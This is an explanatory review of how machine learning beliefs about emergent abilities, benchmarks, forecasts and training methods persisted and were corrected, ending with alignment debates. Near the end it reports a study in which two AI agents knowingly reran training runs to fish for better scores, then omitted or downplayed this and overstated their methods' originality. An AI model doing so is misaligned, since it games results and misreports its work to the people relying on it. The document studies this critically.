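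## Claims about sudden abilities, solved benchmarks and ceilings, 2022–2026

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, but people mostly want to know what a model can do. Some researchers said new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which made progress look more abrupt than it was. Developers often took a high benchmark score as proof that a model had mastered a task, which sometimes overstated its ability. Forecasters and sceptics mostly underestimated progress, expecting models to stall or particular benchmarks to remain unsolved for years.

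### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones don't, and it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. If dangerous abilities also appeared this way, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

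Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Here are six imaginary models, each larger than the one before:

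| Chance of getting a token right | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 81.7% |

The first two columns change steadily, but the last stays near zero for three models and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right, and the next would have about a 50% chance of doing the same, so both might seem to lack the ability completely.

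Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers, the jumps became steady improvement. Even the smallest model scored above chance when they kept marking whole answers but used more questions. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gave credit only if the model rated the right option most likely.

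Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete because it did not let them predict when a score would start to rise.

Strict marking can also be justified. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Exact match is the better measure for anyone who needs the sum, and the jump in usefulness is real even if the improvement behind it is gradual.

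### Thresholds in loss and luck in training

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared their scores with training loss instead of model size. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and school mathematics problems in both languages, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the probability models assigned to the right option also began to rise near that point, so strict marking can't fully explain the threshold.

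Once the loss was below 2.2, though, scores rose gradually as the loss kept falling. The result is good evidence that an ability can be hard to predict from weaker models, but not that it appears all at once.

The Brier score, one of the smoother measures, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Du and colleagues discounted this improvement because a Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75. This also weakens an argument in the 2023 reply, in which Schaeffer and colleagues showed that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the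 Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement could have come from better-judged confidence.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. In its experiments, small transformers of each size were trained many times on tasks such as addition, with different random choices each time. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that learned the task well and one that did badly. Suppose a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that 20% of small models succeed but 80% of large ones do. The average score then rises from 22% to 73%. But developers usually train only one model of each size, so 64% of the time they would see the small model fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a leap from 5% to 90%.

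According to Berti and colleagues, the two groups also appear under continuous measures. They describe a study of 5,755 public models on twelve benchmarks that found no sharp transitions. However, that study pooled models from many developers, which would hide jumps that occur at a different model size in each family.

The belief in sudden abilities was refined. Much of the suddenness came from the scoring, but it remains hard to predict when a score will start to rise. Some people also drew too much from the reply. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented it as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities, although the reply's new experiments with language models covered only two arithmetic tasks. As of October 2026, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested.

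### New questions for a school mathematics test

GSM8k is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, so the benchmark was close to saturation, the point where scores no longer distinguish good models from one another. Many researchers suspected contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included test questions or answers.

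Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked this by paying people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. People shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder.

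Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old test's text, a sign that they might have memorised it, tended to have larger drops. But this accounted for only about a third of the variation, so memorisation was probably not the only cause.

The strongest models scored about the same on both tests. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. The suspicion that models were only reciting answers was therefore wrong, although some scores were too high. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen some of the answers.

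Results were similar on the much harder problems in *First Proof*, a set of new research questions for professional mathematicians. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch right.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the fix. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems, after engineers had removed many faulty ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described it as a more reliable measure, and developers soon reported scores on it for most new models.

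OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores eighteen months after releasing the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the description didn't ask for.

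That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. Most of the remaining improvement would then have to come from guessing or remembering what the tests required.

Some of the benchmark had leaked into the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them mentioned the release that introduced the required setting. When OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced details of certain problems or their official fixes. OpenAI did not estimate how much this contamination raised scores. The audit also does not show that the models were poor programmers, because the faulty tests had rejected correct work.

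OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

### Submitting 27 models and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena lets visitors type whatever they like instead of using a fixed list of questions. They see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

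Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see what effect this could have, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

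That difference is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way, but a company that publishes only its best result can benefit from such errors. If it submits 27 equally good versions with that much random error, the luckiest will score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best is genuine. The paper's simulations gave larger gains, but the reported sizes are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

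Companies with more models on the site also collected more of its prompts, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Most of the group worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the result, which they disclosed. The experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless.

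### Expecting language models to stall

Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Only 17% expected that scaling up existing techniques could solve every important problem in the field, far fewer than respondents had guessed. About half thought some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory. About 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years, and 62% expected this within thirty.

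The survey shows how little confidence most researchers had in the approach that produced the next four years of progress, but not all of the answers are failed forecasts. The statement about scale was extreme, and later models also relied on new training methods, so their success does not prove the 17% who agreed with it right. The predicted collapse in funding could still happen by 2032.

Scale had already succeeded in one case where experts had expected to need a new design. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's architecture or training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues pointed out that Google's PaLM, with a similar design and three times as many parameters, later scored well above chance.

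In the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that most readers first found GPT-3 disappointing and that scaling was still a minority view two years later. Gwern was a committed advocate of scaling, but the survey supports the second point. Later notes in the essay also identify Gwern's mistakes, including a forecast that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models.

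ARC-AGI seemed to be better evidence of a ceiling. François Chollet published these coloured-grid puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Language models improved from 0% in 2020 to about 5% in early 2024, and that June the organisers of a prize for solving the puzzles declared that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more compute. The organisers could fairly say that o3 used new ideas, since OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, but the stall they had declared was over. The organisers released a harder version in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it in February 2026.

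### Forecasts with numbers and dates

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, when models solved about 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most forecasters did, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

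*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, were further off than AI experts. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

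Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd had also misread low scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks tiny. Starting from 2%, someone who expects two more points at each step predicts 10% after four steps, while four doublings give 32%. This error, like the jump in exact-match accuracy, comes from assuming that equal steps in ability produce equal steps in the score.

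Not every forecast was too low. In a separate survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far, and that Todd's own forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. So the evidence that forecasts were too low is strongest for abilities, especially in mathematics and programming, and for periods longer than a year.

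Epoch AI has since announced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). All were unsolved in August 2026, so there was no answer key to leak. Models must prove or disprove a formal statement in a form that software can check.

### How long the corrections took

Schaeffer and colleagues answered the claim about sudden abilities in about a year, because they could query the GPT-3 models and rescore published results. Testing what a high score meant took longer and required more work. GSM1k came three years after GSM8k, and people had to write 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones. SWE-bench Verified lasted eighteen months, and engineers had to examine each problem in the audit by hand. To find the private tests on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of votes from the site themselves.

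The release of new models was enough to test forecasts of slow progress. Todd's FrontierMath forecast failed within five months. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a leading journal, and had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

A general expectation that AI will stall is harder to correct, since people who hold it can always name another task that models haven't done yet. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who do this after every advance. He writes that twenty years earlier, even cautious computer scientists would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

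## What kept the errors in place and what corrected them

Between 1969 and 2026, machine learning researchers held at least nine technical beliefs that later evidence overturned or narrowed. The years when most researchers changed their minds are estimates, because few surveys covered these questions.

| Belief | Stated | First contrary evidence | Most of the field changed its mind | Sustaining conditions | Correcting evidence |
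|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can train a useful network with several layers | 1969 | 1986 | 2012 | Costly check, extrapolated range, ignored anomaly | A deep network won the ImageNet contest |
| Deep networks need unsupervised pretraining | 2006 | 2010 | After 2012 | Untested explanation | Deep networks trained well from random starting weights |
| A network with more parameters than examples will overfit | No single date | 1989 | 2016–2019 | Extrapolated range, ignored anomaly | Networks that could fit random labels still did well on new images; double descent |
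| Adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear | 2014 | 2016 | 2019–2023 | Untested explanation, ignored anomaly | Enlarged images were no easier to attack; altered images with wrong labels taught networks real categories |
| Batch normalization works by steadying each layer's inputs | 2015 | 2015 | 2018 | Untested explanation, ignored anomaly | Networks still trained fast with unsteady inputs |
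| High scores on reading tests show human-level reading | 2018 | 2017 | 2019 | Proxy measure, inherited setup, ignored anomaly | Models failed on questions with distractions added or clues removed |
| Extra compute should go mostly into model size | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 | Inherited setup, costly check, extrapolated range, ignored anomaly | Chinchilla beat a model four times its size |
| New abilities appear suddenly as models grow | 2022 | 2022 | 2023, in part | Proxy measure, inherited setup | Other ways of scoring the same models showed steady gains |
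| Larger language models will soon stall | By 2022 | 2020 | Gradually since 2022 | Proxy measure, costly check, ignored anomaly | Newer models kept improving |

The six sustaining conditions are:

- Untested explanation: a method works, so nobody tests the reason given for it.
- Inherited setup: later studies copy a choice made in the first one, so their agreement is not independent.
- Proxy measure: what researchers measure stands in for what matters, and the two can come apart.
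- Costly check: the experiment that could refute the belief is too expensive, or open to too few people.
- Extrapolated range: researchers fit a belief in one range and apply it far outside.
- Ignored anomaly: a contrary result is in print, but researchers explain it away or pass over it.

Ignored anomalies appear in seven of the nine cases, and each of the other conditions in three.

### Untested explanations and unequal tuning

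*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* shows how a guess can turn into an accepted explanation. It quotes a later paper that called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *Troubling Trends* with Zachary Lipton, also admits that he wrote, without running an experiment on the effect of dimension, that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room. He and Lipton prefer the approach of the paper that introduced dropout, a regularisation method, which compared dropout to sexual reproduction but kept the speculation in a section headed "Motivation".

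Researchers can also give the wrong reason for an improvement. By 2017, several new designs for language models had beaten the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text one word at a time. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) suspected that the new designs had won only because they had better hyperparameters. They gave three designs the same number of parameters and tuned them with the same automatic program. The scores below are perplexities on a standard collection of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

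| Design (24 to 28 million parameters) | Earlier published score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network designed by a search program | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Every design improved, but the oldest improved most and performed best. Differences of more than one point were larger than chance would explain. On a third dataset the designs performed almost equally well, so the safest conclusion is that the new ones had no clear advantage. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported that a well-tuned LSTM could outperform more complex designs.

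Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, got a similar result for GANs, which generate images by training one network to fool another that tries to spot fakes. They compared seven versions using the same network design. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper.

In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, papers published over four years had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that the real gains were marginal. One widely cited paper had started from a stronger network than its rivals. Before any metric learning, that network's top match on a set of car photographs was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the rivals' network. Most papers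 also had no validation set and tuned directly on the test data. Reusing test data had barely changed the ranking of ImageNet models, but in metric learning the steady rise in reported accuracy largely disappeared under fair comparison.

These results fit a general argument in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) that findings are less reliable where researchers have more freedom in their methods and more teams compete for a positive result.

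The 2020 advice on compute came from careful measurements, and the belief about overfitting came from mathematics that was correct for simpler models, so untested explanations don't account for every error.

### Copied choices

Agreement among many studies is weaker evidence if their shared methods kept them from disagreeing. Developers who copied GPT-3's token count could not learn from one another's models whether training on more text would help. Most reports that abilities appear suddenly as models grow relied on the same two scoring rules, so they could have agreed even if the scoring created the apparent jumps.

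*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which a copied experimental choice made people too pessimistic. Several well-known papers warned that AI models would quickly get worse as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. Their experiments trained each new model only on the output of the one before, as if developers would discard all human-made data. When researchers instead added new data to the old, models got little or no worse. Several members of the *Position* group had worked on the studies that showed this, so they were judging a dispute they had taken part in.

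In 2020 an OpenAI paper gave an equation for how far a model's output shifts when one generates several answers and keeps the best. Other studies used the equation before it was found to give only an upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correction changed those studies' results.

Copying can also stop a community from collecting the evidence it needs. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly chose between two methods, using whichever looked better so far. If everyone saw everyone else's results, a few unlucky early trials could make the whole group drop the better method, and then nobody produced the data that would have corrected the mistake. Groups with fewer connections took longer but were right more often. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found in simulations that this advantage appears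 mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the methods are nearly equal. Still, the model resembles what happened after 1969, when work on neural networks survived mostly among engineers outside mainstream AI.

Many groups used batch normalization in different networks, so their agreement that it worked was good evidence, although they copied the explanation of why it worked.

### Proxies, cost and extrapolation

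Metric learning also provides an extreme example of a bad proxy. One of its standard measures tends to rise with the number of categories in the data. Musgrave and colleagues applied it to an untrained network with random weights and got 23.6 out of 100 on a dataset with about 200 categories, but 81.2 on one with about 20,000. In the compute case, by contrast, developers wanted to lower loss and measured it correctly, so the error did not come from a bad proxy.

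Fair comparisons can require a lot of compute. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of training runs even with few hyperparameters, and repeating the GAN study would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor. But compute requirements don't explain why some beliefs lasted. The experiments that refuted the original explanation of batch normalization and the linear explanation of adversarial examples needed little compute, yet they took three and two years, respectively, to appear.

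Neural networks were held back partly by the available computers. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are as good. By Hooker's account, backpropagation dates from 1963, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics processors, built for games and films, were much better at them. In 2012 a Google group used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

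Banks were using networks with several layers to read cheques in 1996, so Hooker goes too far in writing that such networks could not be trained on the older processors. Better starting weights also mattered. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Hooker's concern is still reasonable, because chips built for mainstream networks can make unusual designs look worse than they are. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised ones. In 2020, developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years.

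Extrapolation contributed to the errors in three cases, but not to the mistaken beliefs about batch normalization or to the linear explanation, which were wrong even for the networks their inventors had studied.

### How contrary results get lost

People forget results that don't fit their beliefs. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls regularly citing three twin studies that showed a strong genetic effect. A fourth study found otherwise. The researcher knew it well and had worked with the people who ran it, but left it out of talks for a year or two without noticing.

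Citations can make this worse. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations among 242 papers on the belief that, in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscles produce a protein called beta amyloid, which then injures them. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened the belief. Papers with no data of their own repeated it, and some cited a hypothesis as fact. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), which mistakenly describes the patients as having Alzheimer's, four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and two of those used the same data without citing each other.

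*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies frequently cited papers that favoured the operation, but a paper questioning whether it worked received only two citations. Carelessness adds to the problem. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles gave no support to the claim.

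According to a famous machine learning story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work until someone realised that the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones. In other versions the clue is the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed, and the tanks may be American, Soviet or both. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 but finds no original report. The story probably began with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about a project whose researchers had chosen their photographs to avoid the problem.

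Gwern also found a similar story forming. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would notice. By the next year, an article was describing the flaw as an accident. Models do learn misleading clues, as the reading tests showed, and this may be why so few people checked the tank story.

Some contrary results are never published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens to a claim when journals prefer positive results. Suppose a test supports a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A reader who knows these rates should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 12 (0.6/0.05) after a positive result and by 0.42 (0.4/0.95) after a negative one.

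Twenty tests of a false claim will produce about one positive result and 19 negative ones. If all of them are published, the odds fall roughly a millionfold. If only a tenth of the negative results are published, readers see one positive result and about two negative ones, and the odds go up:

12 × 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 2.1

Demanding more evidence doesn't help here, because each new batch of papers doubles the odds again. The bias can be this strong. Among antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, journals published 37 of 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative ones as negative.

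The model assumes that researchers keep testing the claim. It therefore fits the explanation of batch normalization, which almost nobody had tested, less well than it fits reports that a new method beats an old one.

Even a published criticism may have few readers. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Nakkiran's paper showing that some adversarial examples are "just bugs" has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. They also describe Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

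### What kinds of evidence changed minds

The most informative experiments about causes were those that could easily have produced the opposite result, such as adding noise after batch normalization or shifting labels to study adversarial examples. Such tests can require few resources, but they mostly persuade specialists, and some textbooks still teach the old explanation of batch normalization.

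Independent reanalysis of existing results exposed some errors without new experiments, as in the correction of the Chinchilla formula and the rescoring of supposedly sudden abilities. This approach requires access to the results and leaves any flaws in the original data uncorrected.

New test data can show whether a score holds up, and sometimes it does. New reading questions revealed that some models relied on clues, while new school mathematics problems showed that the strongest models were not merely reciting answers. But a new test can have its own faults, as the new ImageNet photographs did.

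Working systems persuaded the most people. The 2012 ImageNet result won over most skeptics of deep networks, and Chinchilla changed how developers divided their compute. But a working system is poor evidence of why the old belief was wrong, and the 2012 winners still expected pretraining to help.

Researchers often found an error before they found its cause. Deep networks succeeded in 2012, two years before anyone proposed saddle points as the reason training seldom got stuck. Researchers reported the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs in 2019 and identified its main cause in 2020. DeepMind overturned the 2020 advice on compute in 2022 but misidentified why it was wrong. Other researchers worked out the main cause two years later.

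A correction can introduce a new untested explanation. The evidence against the old explanation of why batch normalization works was much stronger than the evidence for its replacement, which is that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother.

### Whether the conditions predict error

These conditions can't pick out today's wrong beliefs, because true beliefs meet many of them too. The Chinchilla law was expensive to check, and developers soon copied it and applied it to much larger budgets, but its main advice has held up well. The ImageNet rankings rested on an inherited setup and were still nearly right. In the model of Nissen and colleagues, true claims almost always become accepted whether or not journals publish negative results, so a shortage of negative results does not mean that a claim is false.

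An ignored anomaly is especially weak evidence that a belief is wrong. Most of the nine cases include one, but a search for contrary results about nine true beliefs would probably find some too.

Errors that met more of the conditions did not reliably last longer. The advice to use compute mainly for larger models met four and lasted two years, while the belief about overfitting met only two and survived for decades after the first contrary results. A likely reason is that a better way to divide compute was worth a lot of money to every large developer, while nobody lost much by believing the wrong explanation of batch normalization. This is only a guess from nine cases, all chosen because they were errors.

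These conditions help researchers decide what to test. If an explanation is untested, they should remove the supposed cause but keep the method, to see whether the method still works. If a setup was inherited, they should vary the choice that everyone copied. If a claim was extrapolated, they should first check what range the original measurements covered.

### Proposed remedies and AI-written research

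Schaeffer and colleagues argue that machine learning conferences have no good way to correct the papers they publish. Conferences publish most of the field's important work, but unlike journals they generally can't retract a paper or attach a correction. In one case, a prize-winning 2022 paper claimed that a way of compressing training data also protected privacy. Critics replied that the method protected privacy no better than a simple alternative, and that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove. In another case, a researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not value a paper about it.

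One proposal is for the main conferences to add a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same prestige as ordinary papers. Critiques would be peer reviewed, and the authors being criticised would take part in the review. The proposal relies partly on anecdotes and on disputes involving its own proponents, as they acknowledge. But the model of Nissen and colleagues gives the idea some support. In it, false claims became accepted much less often when contrary results grew easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance, and a track for criticising influential papers would have about that effect. It would do less for beliefs that are expensive to check. It could also create a bias if reviewers accepted only successful critiques, since a failed attempt to refute a claim is also evidence.

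Reviewers already have too much to read. ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under new rules, they expected STOC's submissions to rise from about 800 to between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and its public list shows 1,665.

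The rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must disclose substantial use of AI and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone. These measures should discourage people from submitting results they can't explain. They would not have stopped the errors in the table, because the people who made those errors understood their own work and could have given excellent talks.

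AI could also do some of the checking. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, is giving every 2027 submission an AI-generated review to check for factual errors. Cheap automated experiments could remove one of the main obstacles to comparing methods fairly, provided the agents running them report the results accurately.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a new training method. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent method developed by humans, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved none.

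Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

The test covered one task and a few models, so it does not establish a general rate of misreporting. But such misreporting would defeat the purpose of automated checking. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. If an agent reports only that run, readers have no way to know that the other nine, less favourable results existed.

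## Assumptions about the goals that training produces, 2008–2026

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers can measure a model's loss or accuracy, but its goals are much harder to observe, and until recently no system was capable enough for its goals to matter much. Debate about alignment has therefore relied heavily on assumptions about which goals training produces. Pessimists expect alignment to be hard and failure to be catastrophic, while optimists expect ordinary training methods to achieve most of it. Later evidence weakened assumptions on both sides.

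### Conveying human values to a machine

In the late 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that human values are too complex for anyone to write down as a goal for a machine. In one essay, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. If the person also wished for her to survive, she could still be terribly burned, and each added condition leaves out something else the person cares about. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought similar arguments to a wider audience.

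Nate Soares of MIRI made the same point in 2017 with an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. A program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't will pour another bucket if that raises the chance that the cauldron is full from 99% to 99.9%, because flooding the room doesn't lower its score.

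Barnett argued that GPT-4 had undermined part of this case, because it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. A developer could ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answers as the goal that nobody had managed to write down. MIRI had expected this to be difficult. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

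MIRI's researchers had also expected machines to master language much later than they did. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If the remark had been right, a machine able to understand human values would have arrived too late to help with alignment. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later acknowledged that MIRI's researchers had not predicted such good language models so early.

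Their main reply is that the argument concerned what a system cares about, not what it understands. The written record largely supports them. MIRI's technical agenda said that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. But Barnett claims that MIRI expected two hard problems, specifying the values and making a system care about them, and that the first turned out to be easier.

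A model's judgement may also become less reliable when another system searches for outcomes that the model rates highly. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024), two optimists, describe an imaginary hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

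Belrose and Pope meant to show that such a system would fail harmlessly instead of plotting against the hospital. But the example also shows how a usually reliable judge can fail when a planner searches for the plans it rates highest. If a judge gives top marks to one terrible plan in a million, someone who asks about a hundred plans will probably never notice, but a planner that searches a billion will find about a thousand terrible ones. This is close to the problem of adversarial examples, and good answers to ordinary moral questions are weak evidence that a judge avoids it.

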